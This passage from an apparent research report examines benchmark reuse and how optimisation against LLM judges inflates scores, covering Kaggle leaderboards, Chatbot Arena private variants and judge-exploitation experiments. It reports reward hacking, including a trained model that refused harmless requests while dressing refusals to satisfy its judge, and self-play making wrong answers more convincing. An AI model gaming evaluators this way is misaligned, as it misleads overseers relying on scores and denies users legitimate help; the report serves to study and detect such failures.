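| Templates | A fixed routine that works on every item of one type | Templates for each category of case |
| Source data | Facts and habits particular to one source | Six metro networks and their fare rules |
| Answer style | A form of answer that scores well whatever it contains | One structured format for the kiosk's final state |
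| Rubric | Points for unimportant things, and no penalty for faults the rubric omits | The same 22 scoring components |
| Judge model | The model's tastes and blind spots | Claude Haiku 4.5, which helps to grade six components |
| Method of labelling | Mistakes repeated throughout the answer key | One program that computes the expected routes and fares |

Hendriks measured part of the overlap by counting cases with the same start and destination. Of the 149 held-out cases with a defined start and destination, 90 matched at least one training case, and about a tenth matched 31 or more. A script that calls the route planner and the fare calculator in a fixed order also scored well on the held-out cases, getting 84.6 out of 100 under the benchmark's deterministic scoring, compared with 93.6 for the best language model.

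Some scoring errors also recur from one metro system to another. An independent check of the answer key found that, in one type of case, the expected fare was for two adults instead of one in all six systems. This changed no reported score, because the fare has no weight in the score for that category. In another type of case, an agent offers a scenic route although its instructions forbid this. The judge marked the agent down in three systems, while both human raters gave it credit for a valid route. Whether the judge is wrong depends on what a kiosk operator wants, but the same disagreement would presumably appear on any new split built from these templates.

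Hendriks also trained small models on examples in which a larger model had scored at least 90% under the deterministic scoring, and evaluated them with the same scoring. The four-billion-parameter model gained 2.0 points on the held-out cases, although the uncertainty interval just includes zero. It gained 1.7 points on all 955 cases, most of which come from the training partition, so memorising particular cases does not seem to explain the gain. Quirks in the deterministic scoring could still explain it. A broader score, which adds eight components that played no part in choosing the training examples, gives some reassurance because it rose by 1.8 points on the full set. Filtering training examples once is also a much weaker form of optimisation than 200 rounds of search.

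Changing only one row of the table may achieve little. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues replaced the carefully filtered questions of a popular benchmark with questions from non-technical Reddit forums, and the ranking of models hardly changed. That stability is reassuring only if the judge measures general quality, which their other results make doubtful. Altering one important fact in each answer lowered the score by only 13%, whereas rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

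A different judge model may not solve the problem either. Feuer and colleagues asked four judge models from two developers to rate overall quality as well as style, correctness and other criteria. For all four, the style rating predicted the overall rating almost perfectly. Each judge gave both ratings, which may exaggerate the link, and these models date from 2023 and 2024. Still, the result suggests different judges can share quirks, as in the 67% row of the numerical example. Changing the source of the items also has limits, since shortcuts found by automated AI researchers have passed even an out-of-distribution split.

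### Where a second split is enough

A second split detects item luck, which can be the larger problem. If the variance of luck in the example were 4 instead of 0.25, a second split would show only a third of the gain, and the team would know not to trust the original score. The test takes little extra work because the judge and the format already exist. It makes sense to run it first, since a gain that disappears on new items of the same kind needs no further explanation.

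A second split is enough when the score directly measures what people want. Suppose a postal service uses a random sample of its envelopes to test a program that reads postcodes, and compares each reading with a verified postcode. The score has no quirk, because quality here is the share of postcodes read correctly. With variances of 1 for quality and 0.25 for luck, a second split would show 80% of the gain. That is less than the 89% in the first example, but all of it is real improvement in quality.

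A second split can reliably measure the system's performance only if its labels are correct, its examples are sampled from the population on which people will use the system, and its results have not guided the search. If some results have guided the search, the bounds on adaptive reuse limit how much chance can inflate the score again.

The fares in MetroLLM-Bench come fairly close to this ideal, because a metro operator wants correct fares for their own sake. The independent check confirmed 36 of the 38 expected fares and all 38 routes. But Hendriks designed the cases instead of sampling them from real passengers' requests, so a high score on the held-out cases shows that a model handles this kind of designed case. Hendriks also chose the settings for a few of the ranked models using the same held-out cases that determine the ranking. He acknowledges that this makes their scores somewhat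 optimistic, but does not estimate by how much.

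## What competitions and public benchmarks show about test reuse

The bounds on adaptive reuse describe the most harm an optimiser could do to a test set. People do much less harm in practice, as shown by some competitions where the organiser withholds the scores on part of the test set until the end, and by some old benchmarks for which researchers later collected new items.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

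Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions. Competitors receive an unlabelled test set and submit predictions for every item. Kaggle has randomly divided the items into a public and a private part, without revealing which items are in which. A leaderboard shows each submission's public score immediately. The private scores, which determine the winner, appear only after the deadline. In this report's terms, the public part is a scored set and the private part is a second split.

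*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Competitors could adapt to the public items but got no feedback from the private ones, so the difference between the scores estimates how much of a public result is due to luck with those particular items.

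They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one, a line fitted to all submissions' public and private accuracies was close to the line where the two are equal. The exception had not split its test data randomly. They then looked at only the 10% of submissions with the highest public accuracy, where any overfitting should be worst. Among the four competitions with the most submissions, the clearest case of overfitting was a public accuracy about one percentage point higher than the private one.

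A finer test found signs of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of its errors would produce a gap as large as the real one. Gaps unlikely to arise by chance were more common than expected, especially among the top 10%, and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern overfitting would produce. But the test treats submissions as independent even though many teams use the same software, and with a test set of 200,000 items even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

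In most competitions the average gap was within two points in either direction. Of the five with larger gaps, one was the competition with the non-random split, and the others had test sets that were small or effectively small. One of these had only 90 public items, and another had about 4,000 items from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

The largest competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public items. If competitors had fixed all their submissions in advance, the margin at 95% confidence would be about half a point. A single optimiser that used all the submissions for the majority-vote attack could have gained about 12 points on coin-flip labels. In the real competition, even the top 10% showed little sign of overfitting. The competition doesn't quite match the single-optimiser case, however, because many separate teams made the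 submissions and none of them saw all the feedback.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most benchmarks have no private test data. For almost ten years, researchers had reported results on the same images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) then built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They drew 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, and gave the label checkers the original instructions. They used the new sets to test models from a decade of research.

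Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The models' ranking hardly changed, as this selection shows.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
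| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Later models' lead grew on new images, whereas it should have shrunk if it had come from adaptation to the original test sets. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

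Recht and colleagues think the scores fell mainly because the new images are slightly harder. To test this, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, changing only how many of the label checkers had to agree that a picture showed its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third, which contained the pictures with the most agreement. Changing the level of agreement required could therefore move average accuracy by about 14 points.

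They acknowledge that adaptation may have lowered every model's score by about the same number of points, which would leave the ranking intact. The steep slopes are also weaker evidence than they look, because a harder test can spread strong and weak models further apart, and this could hide a modest loss from adaptation. The Kaggle results don't have this problem, because a random split means the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance.

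### Newer studies and smaller test sets

A later controlled experiment supports the view that test reuse has mild effects. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, including CIFAR-10. In each run they trained models with 30 random hyperparameter settings, then chose one model by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. The two choices had the same test accuracy in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10, nearly always because they were the same model, but in only 13% of runs on a paraphrase-detection task. In 20 of the 24 comparisons in the main results, the gain from choosing on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of architectures barely changed.

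Because the settings were random, the experiment measures the effect of selecting from a small number of candidates, but not the effect of adaptation. One check with 100 settings instead of 30 gave similar results.

Competitions with small test sets have gone less well. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports on a contest for AI agents that help run industrial equipment. In the planning track, 20 teams averaged 54.0 on the public scenarios and 42.7 on the hidden ones, and the public leader fell from 72.7 to 45.5. The leader's scores are both multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that each set had about eleven items and that the fall amounts to three of them. In the execution track, the average hardly changed, but the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13, from which the report concludes that public scores carried no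 signal. With only 13 teams, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so that conclusion is too strong.

Changes in rank are even harder to interpret than changes in score. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many entries have nearly equal scores, a little noise can reorder them without any overfitting. In *MS MARCO* (2021), which analyses a benchmark for search engines, the leader on 5,793 public queries would on average come third or fourth on a private set. But the private set had only 45 queries, so some changes in rank were likely even without overfitting.

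Two competitors have published their own records. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a Kaggle contest in which the entrant's best private score, 0.860, came from a submission that scored 0.844 in public. Another competitor's model scored 0.856 in public but 0.832 in private, so choosing between the two by public score would have picked the worse one. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) covers an entry tuned on 103 public images. Changes that moved the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to hold up on the private images, while smaller ones did not. A safeguard the entrant built from the same public images did not help. These are single cases, and people with a disappointing private score may be more likely to write about it.

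The same concern applies to ARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC's organisers acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks. Even if 10,000 versions were all fixed in advance, the margin of error on 100 tasks would be 25 points.

### Why the damage is usually small

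One explanation is that models resemble each other, so testing another one adds little chance of a lucky score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. With ImageNet's 50,000 images, the standard bound guarantees that measured accuracy is within one percentage point of true accuracy for about 257,000 models. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. The calculation assumes that the models are fixed before testing. The similarity comes from how people develop models, so an optimiser that deliberately tried very different versions would have less protection.

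Competitors also have little reason to attack the test set. The majority-vote attack begins with hundreds of random answer sheets, which nobody trying to build a good model would submit. On Kaggle the private score decides the prizes, so a team that fits the public items too closely hurts its own chances. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a contest to detect the Higgs boson that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

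Prizes can't explain the ImageNet results, because the public score was the one researchers reported. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers tested a narrow range of models. All of them had come out of standard training on a fixed training set and had learned that set well, and few such models are likely to fit the test images by accident.

The third explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers behave like the Ladder and respond only to clear improvements. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several scores. Few submissions set a record on a single overall score, but when there are ten separate scores, many more can be the best for some user, such as one who cares mostly about coding. For k submissions, the number of test items needed grows only with log k if the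 number of criteria is fixed, but it can grow with √k if the number of criteria grows with log k.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real language model benchmarks. Their attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score, the combined rule falsely took first place in 49% of trials on average. When it released the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had dominated, the rate was 95%. On one benchmark, it rose from 1% to 99%. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development, but their results weaken the case for trusting leaderboards that report many scores just because those that report one have held up.

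*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work showing that a test is also harder to overfit when it has many classes, because a random guess is seldom right. ImageNet, for example, has a thousand classes. Recht and colleagues saw little evidence favouring one explanation over another, and Mania and colleagues expect that several apply at once.

### New problems for grade-school mathematics

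GSM8k is a widely used set of school mathematics problems for language models, and GSM1k is a newly written counterpart. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models on both under the same conditions. Yi-6B-Chat dropped the most, from 43.7% on GSM8k to 35.7% on GSM1k. A model trained specifically for mathematics fell from 82.6% to 75.4%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. These gaps are several times larger than the typical gap on Kaggle, and none is likely to be due to chance.

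Drops in accuracy on new problems do not necessarily come from reuse of scores. The GSM8k problems, or close copies of them, may have been in a language model's training data, which can raise its score even if its developers never looked at that score. The developers may also have used GSM8k results to choose among versions, or the new problems may be somewhat harder. A drop in accuracy alone does not show which of these causes is responsible.

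GSM1k would also miss false gains from learning the answer format. The standard scoring on both sets marks a correct answer as wrong if it does not follow the format of the worked examples, so learning that format would raise a model's scores on the old and new problems alike.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each language model i has a strength π_i and beats model j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). Users keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed test set to memorise.

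Companies can still raise their Chatbot Arena ratings by choosing which variant of a model to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unnamed variants on the site and published only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. To see how much ratings could differ by chance alone, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

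In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the confidence intervals of the two copies' ratings overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it picks the highest of many ratings. Each copy's interval extended about 20 points either side of its rating. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 equally good variants would on average be rated about 20 points too high. That is slightly more than the gap between the two copies, which was wide enough for four other models to rank between them.

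The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect. In their summary, Singh and colleagues report that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but in their main text they report about 50 points from 20. LMArena replies that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports the lower figure if the variants are equally good and only luck separates their ratings. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 ratings would be about 14 points too high. Variants that really differ would produce a larger gain, but part of it would reflect a better model, and LMArena considers finding the best model a proper use of the site.

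LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new users vote on the released model. Fresh votes do remove luck, but if the site pools them with the old ones, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 earlier ones would still leave 60% of the bias. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the operators planned to mark ratings as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed by the site's first public reply, in which the operators stressed that they publish only the released model's score. He thought this failed to address the problem of companies choosing that model from dozens of hidden ones.

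The two sides also dispute whether access was fair. Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few companies, while LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could use it. Both sides have an interest, as LMArena is defending its own policy and several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models.

Another experiment by Singh and colleagues concerns fitting a model to the evaluation as a whole. They trained three copies of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with a language model as judge. The win rate against a rival model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena rightly objects that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the result does not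 measure a gain on the Arena itself. The gain could still be real despite the flat MMLU score, because a model can get better at answering chat prompts without knowing more facts. But it did not carry over to a test with a different format and scoring, and fresh prompts with the same judge could not have revealed that.

### What a private leaderboard cannot detect

Kaggle's private part meets one condition for a blind metric, since it returns no scores before the deadline, but it fails the other because it uses the same format and scoring rule as the public part. Exploiting a quirk in either would raise both scores equally, so the gap between them reflects only luck. The small gaps that Roelofs and colleagues found are therefore good evidence about luck, but they don't show whether competitors exploited quirks. The rebuilt image sets have the same limitation, since Recht and colleagues copied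 the original format as closely as they could.

The 120 Kaggle competitions compared predictions with fixed labels, which leave little room for scoring quirks, so quirks may not have mattered much in most of these contests. Their results therefore do not show how reliable a rubric-based judge would remain when systems are optimised against its scores.

The competitors were also mostly people, each making tens or perhaps hundreds of submissions. They forgot earlier results, got tired and had their own ideas about what a good model should do. An AI agent or a search program can submit thousands of versions and keep every score. The finding that 35,000 submissions from many teams did little harm is therefore weak evidence that 35,000 from one program would do little harm.

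## Controlled experiments in which a judge is optimised against

An experimenter can expose the scoring quirks that a private leaderboard misses by choosing a task that has a better measure of quality than the judge and hiding that measure, the *gold score*, from the optimiser. The optimiser tries to raise the judge's score as usual, while the experimenter records both scores at intervals and plots them against the amount of optimisation. If both scores rise together, the judge is a good guide over that range. If the judge's score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls, the optimiser is exploiting the judge's errors.

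The gold score can come from an answer key, hidden tests, human assessors or a stronger model, and the experiment is only as reliable as that source.

### Where the gold score peaks

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters because collecting enough human ratings was too expensive. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the results. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller judges in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the answer the judge scores highest is selected. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

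They measured optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the judge. Roughly, α reflects how much of the early improvement is real, and β reflects how fast the judge's errors come to dominate. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and that curve correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

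The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The decline is gradual because d grows slowly with n. If the gold score peaked at n = 150, about a third of the gain would be gone at n = 60,000, and losing all of it would take about 25 million samples. Reinforcement learning can lose its gain much sooner. Its curve returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. In these experiments the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By this formula, a run 2.7 times as long as the best one would end with no gain, while the judge's score would still be rising.

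Larger judges had smaller values of β, and training judges on more comparisons also improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the judge more than a smaller one, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

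The gold score here also comes from a model, so the curves leave out any errors that this large reward model makes about what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their language models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### A gold judge that was misled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same design with stronger models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which graded answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its grades. Some of these judges gave a grade immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Each then supplied the reward for training three small language models for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the results on 1,000 new prompts.

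All the judges that graded immediately produced the pattern from 2022. The trained models earned nearly full marks from their own judge but, by the end, poor marks from the gold judge. Making the judge larger only delayed this. But with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising if the judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades.

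| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the gold judge (out of 100) | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate grade | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, immediate grade, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

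The agreement figures come from a fixed set of ordinary answers, which is how developers usually compare judges. They were almost useless for predicting what happened in training. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to a low gold score, and two judges with nearly equal agreement led to opposite results.

The high gold scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of the most successful model, which they had trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had largely stopped doing what users asked. It declined harmless requests and surrounded the refusals with text that made them look correct to a judge. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter this, without success.

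The outputs also misled another judge. Arena-Hard, a newer version of the benchmark that Singh and colleagues used, has different prompts from those in the experiment and uses GPT-4.1 to compare two answers instead of grading one. On its creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model to a much stronger baseline about 90% of the time, which placed the model just below OpenAI's o3. On harder prompts the rate was 39%. A version trained against a judge that compares pairs reached 91% on the creative writing prompts and 86% on the harder ones. Models trained from the other two starting points scored lower on this benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer and may share more weaknesses than two judges normally would.

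The language models received no gold scores during training, but withholding them did not help because the reward judge had learned its standards from the gold judge. In terms of the three-part formula, the two judges' quirks were strongly correlated, so a gain made largely of quirks passed the gold judge's check. The researchers found the problem by reading the outputs.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

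Mathematics problems have an answer key, so a persuasive wrong answer can still be identified as wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used one to study self-play, in which a model learns from its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems, judged them without the key, and then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted over those it had rejected. On the full test set, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

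In a control run, Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key and left everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdict rather than from the training method.

If a is the model's accuracy, the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy is

gap = (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − a × (share of right answers rejected).

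The gap therefore can never exceed 1 − a. When a model is usually right, the judge has few wrong answers to accept. When Zhou let the same model reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. On the factual questions in TruthfulQA, accuracy was 89% and the judge slightly underrated the model.

This also qualifies the headline result. Zhou had deliberately lowered accuracy by making the model answer in a format that suppressed reasoning. The final gap was about 74 points, but 51 of those existed before training because the judge was lenient from the start. Self-play added the other 23, but it doesn't always inflate the judge's scores. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the scores became inflated in only three of five runs.

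Judges that had played no part in the training were also more likely to accept the new wrong answers. Acceptance rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen judge that was more than three times the size of the trained model. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed in one run and 65% on average over three runs. When Zhou used this unanimous panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge outside the panel also accepted a larger share.

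Changing the order of work did help. A judge told to solve the problem itself while looking at the proposed answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before comparing, a procedure known as *commit-first* judging, and the rate fell to 1.2% on a sample of 128 problems. Both judges could see the proposed answer throughout. Zhou concludes that the first judge had anchored on that answer, since the same model solves about 93% of these problems when it works alone.

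Some of the improvement may come from a larger token limit. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems independently could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256. When Zhou used independent solving as the training reward, false acceptances stayed at zero in the audit, but accuracy did not improve.

A test on programming problems showed that the procedure can also backfire. Each judge picked one of 16 programs as the best, and Zhou compared the share of these picks that the judge accepted with the share that passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced the excess of accepted over passing programs from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

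### A shipped judge and a hidden test suite

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, asked whether commit-first judging would protect ordinary software. Eight widely used evaluation frameworks ship 24 default judge configurations for tasks where the judge could commit to an answer first, but none requires it to. Nine tell the judge to work through the problem with the candidate already in view, an instruction that had little effect in Zhou's experiment.

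Gozel then optimised against one of these configurations, the G-Eval metric in the DeepEval package, set up as its documentation recommends. Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, and another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote solutions to four small Python tasks. Sonnet 5 produced eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the best two became the starting point for the next round. Half of a program's score came from tests that the search could use and half from the judge. A separate suite of hidden tests supplied the gold score. Gozel counted a program as *diverged* if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden suite.

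On a task to merge intervals that overlap or touch, 90 of the 96 programs diverged in the first run and 93 in the second. By the end, the judge's average score was about 0.97, but the programs passed only two thirds of the hidden checks. The winning program merged intervals that do not touch, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). No input in the visible tests would expose this error. The judge found the faulty condition, described its effect accurately, and gave it as a reason for full marks.

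Commit-first judging removed the problem on this task. The judge wrote its own solution before scoring began, then compared each candidate with it. No program diverged in either run, and all the final programs were correct.

Commit-first judging made things worse on a second task, reading durations written as text. With the shipped judge, 37 and 41 programs diverged in the two runs, but both runs recovered and ended with correct programs. With commit-first judging, 50 and 75 diverged. The judge's own solution accepted malformed input that it should have rejected, so candidates with the same fault matched it and scored well. One run mostly recovered. The other ended with programs that passed two thirds of the hidden checks, just as the judge's solution did, while the evaluator's score was 0.99.

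| Task and judge | Diverged, shipped configuration | Diverged, commit-first | Judge's own success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | 1 |
| Intervals, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 of 96 | 0 of 96 | 3 |
| Durations, Claude Opus 4.8 | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | 0 |

For the last column, Gozel asked each judge to solve the tasks and ran its answers against the hidden tests. Haiku, the smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task every time and was hardly misled. Opus usually made a version of the mistake it later praised. Gozel concludes that a judge's reliability depends on the task and can't be inferred from the model's size.

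That conclusion is plausible, but three attempts are very few. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If Opus solved the interval task a third of the time, it would have committed to a correct solution in both runs only about one time in nine. Either the complete success of commit-first judging on this task was partly luck, or the probe underestimated the judge's success rate. A useful probe would need perhaps 20 or 30 attempts per task, which would still be cheap, since these 12 calls to Opus cost about 15 pence.

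The experiment has other limits, most of which Gozel states. Only two of the four tasks showed any divergence, because the generator solved the other two correctly from the start. Each main condition on the two informative tasks had two runs, while the comparison with Haiku used single runs. All the models come from one developer. Gozel's preset rule for admitting tasks would have excluded all four, but Gozel reported them anyway. The experiment also lacked a control in which the search chose programs at random. On the interval task the gap appeared in the first round, so the generator's ordinary mistakes may account for much of the divergence, with the search merely failing to remove them.

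The hidden tests were more reliable, catching 15 of 16 programs that Gozel had broken on purpose. Two checks required behaviour that was not in the task descriptions, but leaving them out did not change any count of diverged programs. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has an interest in showing that they fail. But anyone can recompute the scores from the published tests and run records, and repeating the whole experiment would cost about £27.

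### When human assessors confirm the gain

In search engine research, optimising towards a judge has produced gains that people confirm. The evidence comes from TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations. In 2024, teams submitted systems that rank passages for a query. UMBRELA, a language model judge that grades each passage's relevance, ordered the systems much as human assessors did. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that UMBRELA's grades could replace human ones for comparing systems.

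Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated what would happen if every team built the judge, UMBRELA, into its system. They moved the passages that UMBRELA graded highest to the top of each submitted ranking. This consistently improved the rankings under the human grades.

The judge's own scores, however, greatly exaggerated it. On a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, twelve of the altered systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human ones. The judge also became worse at ranking systems. Among the top 60, the share of pairs it ordered differently from the assessors rose from 8% to 18% after the change. Among the top five, it put seven of the ten pairs in the wrong order. People had graded only 27 queries, so the order of the very best systems is uncertain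 even with human grades.

In the later position paper *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz concludes from this and similar studies that building a judge into a system is a good way to improve the system, but that the judge can then no longer measure it properly. The human scores show that the real part of such a gain can be well above zero, although it was about zero in Zhou's self-play experiment.

When a system is optimised further towards a judge, human assessors can end up confirming less of its score. One team in the 2024 evaluation used a language model to re-order a single baseline ranking, which moved it from ninth to fourth place with human assessors and from seventh to third with the judge. The same team built another entry to exploit automatic grading. The team pooled the top passages from 15 rankings, had a language model grade them, and then had the model compare the best ones in pairs.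 That entry came fifth with the judge but 28th with human assessors.

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much a system gains from knowing how its judge works. Their system, Crucible, writes reports with citations, and the judge checks each report for facts that human assessors have listed in advance. When Crucible used the judge's prompts to discard sentences that would fail, its score for well-supported citations rose by about a fifth. When it also had the list of facts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. The researchers do not regard these scores as real achievements. They compared only two reports by eye and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts, though one researcher found the filtered citations more trustworthy.

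The 2025 evaluations suggest that the judge stops distinguishing good systems from better ones. After filtering, the judge scored every version of one team's system between 0.97 and 0.99 for citation support. In a separate task that year, human annotators still saw differences between the team's methods, scoring them from 0.59 to 0.80. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the tasks and measures differ.

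*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a University of New Hampshire page summarising Dietz's argument, adds that developers can also build any safeguard on the judge's side, such as a panel of judges or varied prompts, into the system. Zhou's result with the unanimous panel supports this. The page makes an exception for human judgement because it remains outside the system. This holds for fresh judgements by people, but a reward model trained on human ratings, like the ones that Gao and colleagues imitated, brings an approximation of human judgement inside the optimisation loop.

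### What separates the cases

The experiments differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can suggest explanations but not settle them.

| Experiment | Judged outputs | Feedback to the optimiser | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Dietz, re-ranking | One pass over existing passages | Relevance grades | Improved |
| Gozel, shipped judge | 96 per run | One score per program | Stuck on one task, recovered on another |
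| Zhou, self-play | About 1,000 | Accept or reject | Flat |
| Gao and colleagues, best-of-n | Up to 60,000 per prompt | One score per answer | Rose, then fell |
| Liu and colleagues | Over a million | One score per answer | Fell, or rose falsely |

The judge's competence at the task has the most direct support as a protection against optimisation. Larger reward models withstood more optimisation in the 2022 experiments, and commit-first judging helped only where the judge could solve the problem. But the judge also has to use its competence. Zhou's judge could solve nearly all the problems, yet after self-play it accepted about 90% of the wrong answers it saw.

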